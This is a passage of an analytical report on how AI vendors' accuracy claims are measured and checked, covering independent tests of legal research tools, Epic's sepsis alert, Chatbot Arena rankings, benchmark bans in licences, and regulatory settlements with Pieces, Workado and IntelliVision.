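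The network's advice on comparability suggests that only part of an evaluation needs to be common. Testers should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but they may vary the prompts to learn what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. Likewise, a standard could require every vendor of hiring tools to report recall and precision on the same test and let each employer decide which matters more.

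Existing benchmarks have separate tests for different uses. The TPC has one benchmark for order processing and others for analysing large databases, and NIST reports face recognition results separately for each kind of photograph. This gives buyers figures closer to their own situation, but it also lets a vendor advertise only its best result. The TPC partly addresses this by requiring speed and price to appear together. A similar rule for scribes could require any company that advertises its hallucination rate to give its omission rate alongside it.

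Standards bodies can't force companies to use their metrics. Developers choose whether to submit to NIST's face recognition tests, and MLCommons cannot make a chatbot company advertise its grade. Large buyers can push companies to take part by refusing to consider products without a result from the common test, and regulators have made the test method compulsory for some consumer goods, such as home insulation.

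## The case for testing by outsiders, and what such tests have found

Even with a common metric, a company can influence its own result. It may choose which version of its product to submit, and if it runs the test itself, it also decides the doubtful cases. People who favour outside testing think who runs the test matters more than the choice of metric, and they want independent evaluators to do the measuring.

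Supporters of outside testing argue that vendors can bias results without cheating. Testers have to decide whether an awkward question is fair and whether a vague answer counts as correct, and rules can't cover every case. Vendor staff who hope for a good score will probably settle more of these doubts in the product's favour. An outsider has less reason to do so and loses no sales by publishing a bad result. The main objection is that outsiders know the product less well and may test it on work it was never meant to do.

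### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, both introduced AI research assistants in late 2023. The assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and a language model writes an answer from the documents it finds. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the technique cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

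*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University study, tested these claims with 202 questions. Eighty were general legal research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not later drop the ones the tools answered well.

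The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer was a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It was incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. An answer that was accurate but not thorough counted as correct, which favoured the vendors. A fourth person, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4%.

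| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, but some of their errors were serious. Westlaw's tool produced a claim that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which a state court cannot do on a question of federal law.

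The comparison between vendors depends on whether faulty answers are counted per answer or per word. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so each Westlaw answer had more text in which a mistake could occur. Per 1,000 words, the two tools produced roughly 0.9 and 0.8 faulty answers, almost the same rate. Counting by answer is still reasonable, since a lawyer has to check the whole answer before relying on it.

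### How the vendors replied

The first version of the Stanford study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested the company's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only its practical guides. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a company spokesperson said that this was not the product's intended use and that AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". Thomson Reuters then granted access. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that AI-Assisted Research hallucinated at double the rate of LexisNexis's tool.

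Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, replied that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this with Stanford's 42%. According to Thomson Reuters, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford test included types of questions that customers rarely ask.

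Chance cannot explain the 48-point gap, because the margin of error on 202 questions is about seven points. Leaving out incomplete answers raises Westlaw's accuracy to only 56% (42 ÷ 75), so they explain only part of the gap. Dahn's explanation may account for some of the rest. Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions were deliberately hard and did not reproduce the mix that lawyers ask, which only the vendors know. But the tools did best on the false-premise questions, which are probably the least typical of legal work, and worse on the kinds that lawyers ask. Thomson Reuters may also have graded more leniently, but outsiders cannot check because its reply does not include the questions or the grading rules.

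LexisNexis' chief product officer told Legal Dive that the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination". The company also advertised the result in a post, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which said Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI, the product that Thomson Reuters said was unsuited to the task. The same post said that the promise was "not perfection" and covered only linked citations.

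Read narrowly, that promise means each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and it cited a real case that another judge had decided. They point out that a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still be "hallucination-free" in this sense. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, most legal technology companies have since stopped claiming to be hallucination-free. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, recommended saying "errors" rather than "hallucinations" because people often take a hallucination to mean only an invented case.

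### Later tests of legal products

The Stanford figures are for older products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that both companies have since released newer assistants, Protégé in January 2025 and CoCounsel in August 2025.

In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published a test using 200 research questions from law firms. *VLAIR* reports that Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78%, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the sources 40% and presentation 10%.

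Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in Vals AI's legal research results. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) says that Thomson Reuters took part in an earlier Vals test of other legal tasks. Vals tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The published scores therefore probably overstate how well legal AI products perform in general.

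Researchers who did not need the vendors' approval got much worse results. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis market for comparing the laws of all 50 states. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws, with the correct answers taken from a survey that government lawyers compile. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%. LexisNexis's tool found only 29% of the laws listed in the survey. Westlaw's found 91%, but about half of its yes answers were wrong.

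STARA, which some of the researchers had helped to build, scored highest in this test, at 83%. The researchers found that the government lawyers had missed some laws, and correcting for these omissions raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. For lack of resources, they checked only STARA's apparent mistakes, so some of the other tools' apparent mistakes may also have been correct. A correction as large would raise Westlaw's tool to about 67%. The fair comparison is between the uncorrected figures, where STARA still leads by a wide margin.

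An outsider's scoring rule can matter as much as the outsider's independence. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also from Vals AI, tested 13 general-purpose models with search tools on 413 legal research questions, each with about nine requirements on average. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available credit but met every requirement, with valid citations, on only 42.9% of the questions. Both figures describe the same answers, and a seller could truthfully advertise the higher one alone.

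### Epic's sepsis alert

Epic, which makes the record software used in many American hospitals, also sells a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic measured the program's first version by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83.

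In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the program on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the program flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the program. Changing the alert threshold would have traded missed cases for false alarms, but it could not have raised the AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

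Outside studies of the first version put its AUC anywhere from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The highest result matched Epic's highest figure, and the lowest was below chance. A hospital would have been unwise to rely on any one of these results, including Michigan's.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic replaced a fixed-weight formula with a more flexible type of model, trained it on each hospital's own patients, and adopted a widely used clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* later tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Results varied widely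 between institutions, only a small share of alerts were correct, and the alert burden was high. Because each hospital now trains its own copy, no single figure can describe them all, and the paper recommends that hospitals run their own tests.

### How a company can bend an outside ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by public vote. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. The ranking looks hard to manipulate because companies neither write the questions nor grade the answers.

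*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a way around this. Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of their preferred version. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. The best of several scores tends to be too high, as in the earlier best-of-ten example. In a simulation, testing ten versions added about 100 points to the best score. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means voters should prefer the model about 64% of the time. The researchers also entered private versions of their own and found that a company could gain even by submitting identical models more than once.

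The operators disputed the charge of unfairness, replying that every developer was welcome to submit models, that one company's choice to submit more tests did not wrong another, and that publishing scores for unreleased models nobody else could try made no sense. The first two points address equal access, but the winning score would be inflated even if every company could test ten versions. Publishing the number of private versions behind each score would let readers allow for this, and would not require naming an unreleased model.

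The critics had a commercial interest too, since several worked at Cohere, which sells competing models. But their statistical argument doesn't depend on who made it, and anyone can rerun the simulation.

### Who counts as an outsider

Few of these testers fully fit the ideal. Vals AI acknowledges that at least one company in its legal test was also its customer, and Afane and colleagues tested a tool that some of them had helped build. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes another problem: some evaluators hide part of their method, including companies such as Scale AI that keep their test questions private. AI laboratories have begun to give evaluators access to their internal systems, on terms the laboratories help set.

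*IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) is a harder case. The three work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and they ranked eleven systems from other companies, some of them competitors. The 128 tasks cover spreadsheets, documents, charts, databases and the use of software tools. Iterate.ai had built the test around its own systems. The ranked vendors received no notice or chance to reply before publication.

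The test set is also private, and Stenstrom and colleagues call such a set "unfalsifiable by the reader". They don't think their safeguards fully answer that objection. They released the procedure, with its rules, code and sample tasks, so a reader can reject the scores and still use the method. Stenstrom and colleagues suggest applying it alongside someone else's public test.

The method deals with differences between hosting companies, a problem that independence alone doesn't solve. Businesses often reach a model through one of these companies, and each may run it differently. One model scored 26 through one host, 62 through a second and 68 through a third. The first host accepted only four images per request, while some tasks needed thirteen. Two testers with no stake in the result could publish very different scores for the same model if neither named the host.

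An evaluator's independence is a matter of degree. A buyer can ask who paid for the test, who wrote the questions, who could stop publication, and whether the evaluator competes with the companies it ranks or sells them anything.

### Licences that forbid publishing results

Some vendors use their licence terms to limit outside tests, a practice that comes from database software. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a comparison in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other companies copied the term, now known as a DeWitt clause. A post on Google's developer forum, *DeWitt Clause*, reads the company's terms as requiring written consent before a customer publishes benchmarks of its Cloud Spanner database. According to ConductAtlas' *Benchmark Reciprocity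 Clause*, a customer who publishes a benchmark of Amazon's cloud services instead gives Amazon the right to test the customer's products and publish the results.

Outright bans on benchmarking seem uncommon among the large AI developers, but vaguer restrictions are more common. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) read the terms of nine developers for *Silent Updates*. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit use for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to compete with them, which could plausibly cover some benchmarking. The remaining three had neither restriction. Among smaller vendors, ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* lists a ban in Luma AI's terms.

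Stenstrom and colleagues checked the terms of the providers they had used and found one explicit ban. They published that provider's score without naming the provider, so buyers cannot tell which host the score describes.

It is uncertain how much these terms deter testers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that people regularly break them and that enforcement has rarely gone beyond suspending accounts. But a suspension is enough to end a test, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warns that companies can close a researcher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a competition clause, and according to press reports, its concerns included benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing by researchers who publish their methods,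 have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

Less conspicuous terms can also limit testing. LexisNexis prohibits automated access, so Magesh and colleagues at Stanford had to paste in each question by hand, which is one reason they asked only 202. Even when testing is allowed, the results may become outdated. The Stanford researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during their study, and Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one its published evaluations describe.

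### How often outside results differ from vendors' figures

Three of the products above have both a claim from the vendor and an outside result that bears on it.

| Product | Vendor's claim | Outside result | Possible reasons for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI, 2024 | Linked citations 100% hallucination-free | 17% of answers hallucinated | The claim covers links, the test covers whole answers |
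| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, 2024 | About 90% accurate | 42% accurate | Harder questions, perhaps stricter grading |
| Epic sepsis alert, version 1 | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan, 0.47 to 0.83 across studies | Different hospitals and definitions of sepsis |

Outside tests usually found worse results than vendors claimed. Workado's detector of AI-written text also did worse in outside testing, which led to an FTC case. Some drop is likely even when a vendor is honest, because companies tend to advertise their best result. That result probably includes some good luck that a new test won't repeat.

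These cases can't show how often vendors overstate their products, because researchers are more likely to test a claim that looks doubtful. The Stanford researchers chose their subject partly because the companies' promises were so bold. Suppose 20 of 100 vendors overstate their accuracy, and researchers test ten of those 20 but only five of the other 80. Two-thirds of the published tests would expose an overstatement, although only a fifth of the vendors had overstated their accuracy.

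Other pressures hide bad results. A vendor can refuse access, withdraw before publication or forbid benchmarking, and vendors that expect to do badly have the most reason to do so. Nobody knows which effect is larger. In law, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that evaluations appear slowly and measure different tasks, so even an average of all of them would not be meaningful.

A better estimate would come from testing every product in a category, whatever its maker claims. Draper and colleagues came close to this with seven AI scribes. A large buyer could go further by requiring an outside test of every bidder's product and publishing each score beside the vendor's advertised figure.

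## How regulators have treated AI companies' metrics

Between September 2024 and August 2025, Texas and the FTC settled three cases over claims that AI companies had made about their own products. The claims concerned the error rate of hospital summaries, the accuracy of a detector of AI-written text, and a promise that face recognition software had no bias. Neither regulator had a special rule for such metrics, so both relied on general bans on deceptive selling and treated the companies' statements as ordinary factual claims. Because the cases settled, no court ruled on whether that approach was right.

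### Pieces Technologies and the "severe hallucination rate"

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. In August 2023 it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries within seven months of going live, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The company said it guaranteed its low rate in its contracts. Its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, predicted a rate below one error per million summaries, which suggests that Pieces was counting errors per summary. Pieces compared its rate with studies that had found serious factual errors in as many as 10% of patients' medical records. That comparison flattered the product, because a full record contains far more text than a summary and so has more room for error.

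The rate that Texas later investigated was a hundred times lower. The 2023 announcement had also written its figure as "<.001", which as a proportion equals 0.1%. The later advertisements, as quoted in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, used "<.001%", which means less than 1 per 100,000. A hospital could not tell from the advertisements whether the software had improved that much, Pieces had narrowed its definition of "severe", or someone had added a percent sign to a proportion.

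Reviewers have to check many summaries to show that error rates are this low. If they check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. A claim of less than 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 summaries without a severe error, and a claim of less than 1 per 100,000 needs about 300,000. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries would take one doctor more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces had enough summaries to check, since Fierce Healthcare reports that its software had written over 5.4 million by September 2024, but only the ones someone had checked count as evidence. If Pieces counted errors per sentence instead, and its summaries were as long as TORTUS's notes, about 10,000 summaries would have been enough to support the claim of less than 1 per 100,000.

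Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced the settlement on 18 September 2024. According to his office's press release (Texas Attorney General, 2024), at least four major Texas hospitals had been sending patients' data to Pieces in real time. The state called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may have misled hospitals about how reliable and safe the software was. The announcement did not include the state's own estimate of the error rate, so hospitals learned that the figure of 1 per 100,000 was doubtful but not how far off it might be.

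Pieces had also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, the same number as its severe rate. Without definitions, a buyer could not know whether "critical" meant something worse than "severe" or the same thing.

### What Pieces agreed to do

The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a Texas agreement in which a company promises to follow certain terms. The parties filed it in a state court in late August 2024, and its terms run through 2029 (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*).

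Under the agreement, whenever Pieces uses a metric in its marketing, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. According to WilmerHale, Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* gives the same interpretation, while the National Law Review treats the auditor as part of the disclosure duty. If an audit can replace disclosure, Pieces could have its rate confirmed without publishing what "severe" means. A hospital would then have better reason to believe the figure, but still could not compare it with a competitor's.

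The other terms require Pieces to:

- make no false or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, testing methods, monitoring or the definitions of its metrics
- disclose any financial arrangement with people who endorse its products
- tell customers what types of data and models it used for training, what the product is for, and what its known limits and risks are
- warn customers about misuse that could make errors more likely
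- give users the documents they need to watch for patterns of inaccuracy
- answer the state's questions about compliance within 30 days.

Kelley Drye suggests that buyers use these terms as a checklist when vetting other vendors. Several of the terms would help a hospital more than the metric itself, since staff could use a list of known weaknesses to decide where to look for errors.

Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. But under *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58* (Public.Law), breaking this kind of agreement, called an assurance, is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning it is sufficient proof unless the company rebuts it. The state may also reopen the matter at any time.

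### Pieces' defence

Pieces denied wrongdoing and accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces said that the agreement concerned only how the company reported hallucination rates and did not mention safety, that nothing showed the public had ever been at risk, and that the state could rescind the agreement on request after one year. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal, in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, that it believed it had "accurately set forth its hallucination rate".

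Pieces mainly argued that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital stays, and said it had spent several years building its own, based on severity. That gap was real and explains why Pieces had to invent a category. But it also made a published definition more necessary, because hospitals had nowhere else to look up what "severe" meant. The lack of a shared system also doesn't help show that Pieces counted correctly under its own.

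### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that labelled text as written by a human or by AI. It advertised 98% accuracy and said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC disputed both claims in an April 2025 complaint.

CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* reports that, according to the complaint, Workado had not built or trained the model behind its product but had taken it from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. The model's developers had trained it only on academic writing, with text from ChatGPT but not from competing chatbots. When they tested it on non-academic text, it recognised just 53.2% of the AI-written samples. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy, so even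 an accurate result for essays would not have shown how well the product worked for them.

Chris Mufarrige, who ran consumer protection at the FTC, said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The figures do not quite establish that, because 98% and 53% measure different things. Workado's claim covered both human and AI-written text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) gives the 53% as the share of AI-written text that the model classified correctly, which is its recall. Overall accuracy also depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human writing. On an even mix of human and AI-written text, two detectors with 53.2% recall could perform very differently:

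- If it also flagged half of the human texts, it would be right 51.6% of the time, about as often as a coin.
- If it never flagged a human text, it would be right 76.6% of the time.

Neither result is close to 98%. Even with no false alarms, a detector that misses 46.8% of AI-written text can reach 98% accuracy only if AI wrote no more than about 4% of the texts it checks (0.02 ÷ 0.468). The FTC's case against the claim therefore holds up, but its announcement called the 53% an "accuracy rate" when it was the share of AI-written text detected, and buyers need to understand that kind of difference.

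Workado also offered a paid version that it said could make AI-written text undetectable, which would let customers evade Workado's own AI detector if the claim were true.

### The duty to keep evidence and publish it

Workado settled through a consent order, which binds a company's future conduct, usually without an admission or a court ruling on the facts. The FTC approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. The order bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC on its compliance for several years. The customer letter the FTC drafted includes the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims."

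CyberScoop quotes a condition requiring Workado to have adequate, timely evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats it. CyberScoop takes this to mean that the company has to keep retesting as new chatbots appear. A detector that worked well on the chatbots of 2023 may miss text from newer ones, so a figure on a website can become false even if it was true at launch.

The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim. This would combine two of the main views on vendor metrics, that companies should have proof and that customers should be able to read about it. The FTC's summary of the final order doesn't mention this duty, but neither did its April summary, even though the proposed text included it. Such a description may not be very informative, as vendors' vague answers on the GovAI Coalition's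 form showed.

### IntelliVision and the meaning of "bias"

IntelliVision advertised its face recognition software as having one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". It also claimed that it had trained the software on millions of faces and that photographs and videos could not fool it. The FTC announced a complaint and settlement in December 2024 and approved the final order the next month by a vote of 5–0.

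Three of the four claims were fairly easy to check. According to the complaint, IntelliVision's software was not among the hundred best algorithms in NIST's tests, and the company had trained it on images of only 100,000 people and lacked adequate evidence that it could detect fakes. The claim about bias was harder to check because people disagree about what counts as bias. The complaint relied on differences in the software's false positive and false negative rates across sex and race.

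In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) supported this charge but declined to define bias as unequal error rates. He wrote that bias could instead depend on whether the developers meant to discriminate, how carefully they had tried to avoid artificial disparities during training, or whether a disparity reflected something real that the software was meant to capture. In his view, the FTC did not have to choose among these definitions because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, leaving customers to interpret it. The company therefore had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

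Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women try to unlock a door with software like this, and it wrongly rejects 10 of the men and 30 of the women. The vendor might call the software unbiased because it was trained on equal numbers of men's and women's photographs, but many buyers would call it biased because it wrongly rejects women three times as often. Under Ferguson's reasoning, a vendor that advertised "zero bias" without explanation would need evidence that its software was unbiased in both senses, and its own test would disprove the second.

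Companies have a strong reason to define their terms. A claim of "zero bias" is almost impossible to substantiate if it means equal error rates, because NIST has often found large differences between groups and no finite test can prove that a difference is exactly zero. A vendor could prove a narrower claim, such as that its software wrongly rejected men and women at rates within half a percentage point of each other in a named test.

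The same reasoning applies to Pieces, whose advertisements did not specify what was being counted or define "severe". Pieces would need evidence for the most demanding combination of meanings that hospitals could reasonably have assumed, so the lack of an industry classification would increase the evidence it needed.

The concurrence is one commissioner's opinion, not a ruling, though Ferguson has since become the FTC's chairman.

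### Microsoft's Copilot figures

In 2025 the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the advertising industry's system of self-regulation, examined Microsoft's claims for Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. Microsoft had advertised that 67%, 70% and 75% of users said they were more productive after 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks, respectively. NAD found that Microsoft's study showed users felt more productive but was a poor fit for an objective claim about productivity. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

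The problem resembles Quaker State's in the motor-oil case, where good measurements of one thing could not support a claim about another. People can feel faster but spend the time they saved correcting the assistant's mistakes. The rising percentages could also mislead, because if people who found Copilot useless stopped using it, the share of satisfied users would increase even if nobody's work improved. To support a claim about productivity, a company could time comparable employees on the same tasks with and without the assistant and check the quality of their work.

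### The FTC's 2026 proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement concerns companies that deliberately change what their AI systems produce and, despite the word "accuracy" in its title, has little to do with advertised numbers. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the commission approved the proposal 2–0. The proposal responded to an executive order that told the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter a system's outputs because of state laws.

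According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington, the FTC argues that AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate, objective and useful answers within the limits of the technology. Users reasonably expect this, so a company may deceive them if it secretly designs a system to pursue a different aim, even to comply with a state law. The FTC's main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, under which AI companies may be liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems. In the FTC's view, that liability could push developers to change outputs in ways users don't expect. A company could avoid deception by disclosing its aim prominently rather than in fine print.

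In the Workado case, the FTC compared an advertised figure with a measured one. Under the proposal, it would compare a designer's purpose with what users expect, without needing a measurement. The FTC says that errors caused by technical limitations, including hallucinations, generally do not raise the same concern. The new theory would therefore usually not cover an AI scribe that invented a fact in every third note, although an advertisement claiming that it rarely did so could still be deceptive under the ordinary rules. The theory could cover a chatbot with the best score on every factual benchmark if its maker secretly slanted its answers on one subject.

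The proposal need not conflict with the IntelliVision case, in which the FTC objected to unequal error rates between groups. A vendor that adjusts its software to equalise those rates is pursuing an aim besides overall accuracy, but it discloses that aim if it advertises equal error rates. A vendor that made the adjustment without telling buyers would be at greater risk.

### Objections to the proposal

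*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint submission by those two digital-rights groups and EFF, asks the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The groups argue that Section 5 covers companies' claims about their products, not what an AI system writes, which they consider protected speech. They approve of the FTC's cases against Workado and IntelliVision because each concerned a claim about what a product could do. The remedy in such a case is to stop making the claim. They argue that the proposal would instead require a company that had called its product accurate to build it to the FTC's idea of accuracy or publish a disclaimer.

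They also argue that accuracy doesn't mean the same thing for every kind of AI. Its meaning is clear enough for software that classifies medical images, because the output can be checked against labelled cases. It is less clear for a tool that assesses job applicants, and they call it incoherent for a whole language model. A chatbot's individual statements can be true or false, but the groups compare the model as a whole to a search engine, which has no single correct list of results. This is a strong objection to any general accuracy standard, but it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a specific advertised figure, since a company that publishes a percentage must have chosen something to count.

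The groups also object that the FTC cites no survey, complaint data or study of users, even though its proposal rests on what users expect from AI systems. It does cite advertisements, but they make different promises. xAI marketed its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic said it had trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The groups take this as a sign that companies already compete on openly declared differences. The FTC often interprets advertisements without a survey, but here it is attributing a single expectation to the users of many different products.

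The groups prefer disclosure rules limited to facts. They suggest model cards and publishing system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. They are wary of requiring companies to publish benchmark scores, because research has found that many benchmarks poorly measure what they are meant to measure. For now, they see benchmarks as more useful for supporting claims that companies choose to make.

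*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a research and advocacy group, argues that obeying a state's AI law cannot be deceptive and that breaking one is more likely to be deceptive. It adds that only Congress can override state AI laws, and that Congress has failed to pass a moratorium on them. The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, shares the FTC's concern that conflicting state laws will burden AI companies. But its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government and asks the FTC to deal narrowly with state restrictions on interstate commerce.

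The FTC took comments on its policy statement until 31 July 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed it as proposed, with no effective date. Even a final version would have limited force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) explains that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give. The FTC would still have to persuade a court that a particular company had broken Section 5.

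### How strong the record is

The three settlements show that regulators are willing to apply existing law to metrics that companies invent. The table compares what each regulator had to work with and what it obtained.

| | Pieces | Workado | IntelliVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Severe hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000 | 98% accuracy | "Zero gender or racial bias" and top-ranked accuracy |
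| Regulator | Texas | FTC | FTC |
| Published measurement from outside the company | None | Test by the model's developers | NIST's face recognition tests |
| Main duty for future claims | Explain each metric, or use an auditor | Hold current evidence | Hold competent and reliable tests |
| Payment announced | None | None | None |

The FTC's evidence was most specific when someone else had already measured the product. It used NIST's tests to contradict IntelliVision's claimed ranking, and it compared Workado's claimed 98% with a figure from a test by the model's developers. Texas published nothing comparable for Pieces and used more tentative wording. The FTC can also act without an outside test, as it did over IntelliVision's claim that nobody could fool its software. But buyers learn more from a case that reveals a measured error rate than from one that only removes a claim.

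The penalties are too small to show that advertising an unsupported figure is unprofitable. Under Section 5, a consent order mainly affects what a company does next, and the FTC could seek up to $53,088 for each violation of Workado's final order. A company that has not yet settled risks having to withdraw the claim, write to its customers and accept supervision, which in Workado's case lasts up to 20 years. Those consequences may deter a small firm whose customers read the letter, but they are modest if the figure has already brought in years of sales. Pieces raised $25 million, with two health systems among the prominent investors, about a week before its settlement became public.

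None of the three is a leading AI developer. Microsoft answered to a voluntary body that can recommend changes but can't fine anyone. State lawsuits against OpenAI involve a much larger company and might eventually produce the court rulings these cases lack. Until then, a vendor could still argue that its professional customers understood the technical meaning of a term like "severe", and it's unclear how a judge would rule.

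Hospitals and other business buyers can act without waiting for a regulator. Under the Texas statute, a settlement like Pieces' leaves individuals' rights to sue intact, and a contract may provide a more direct remedy. Pieces said it guaranteed its hallucination rate in its contracts, so a hospital that found a higher rate could claim under the guarantee. Its chances would depend on whether the contract specified what counts as a severe hallucination, what the rate is measured against, and who does the counting.

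## Whether a secret formula can be trusted: credit scores

Texas made Pieces Technologies explain its metric, but a company can explain a metric without publishing its formula. American lenders have relied for decades on credit scores with secret formulas. A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on a loan. Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) sells the best-known scores. Its main rival, VantageScore, began as a joint venture of the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which keep records of people's loans and repayments. Lenders can trust these scores without seeing the formulas because they can compare the scores with how borrowers later repay their loans.

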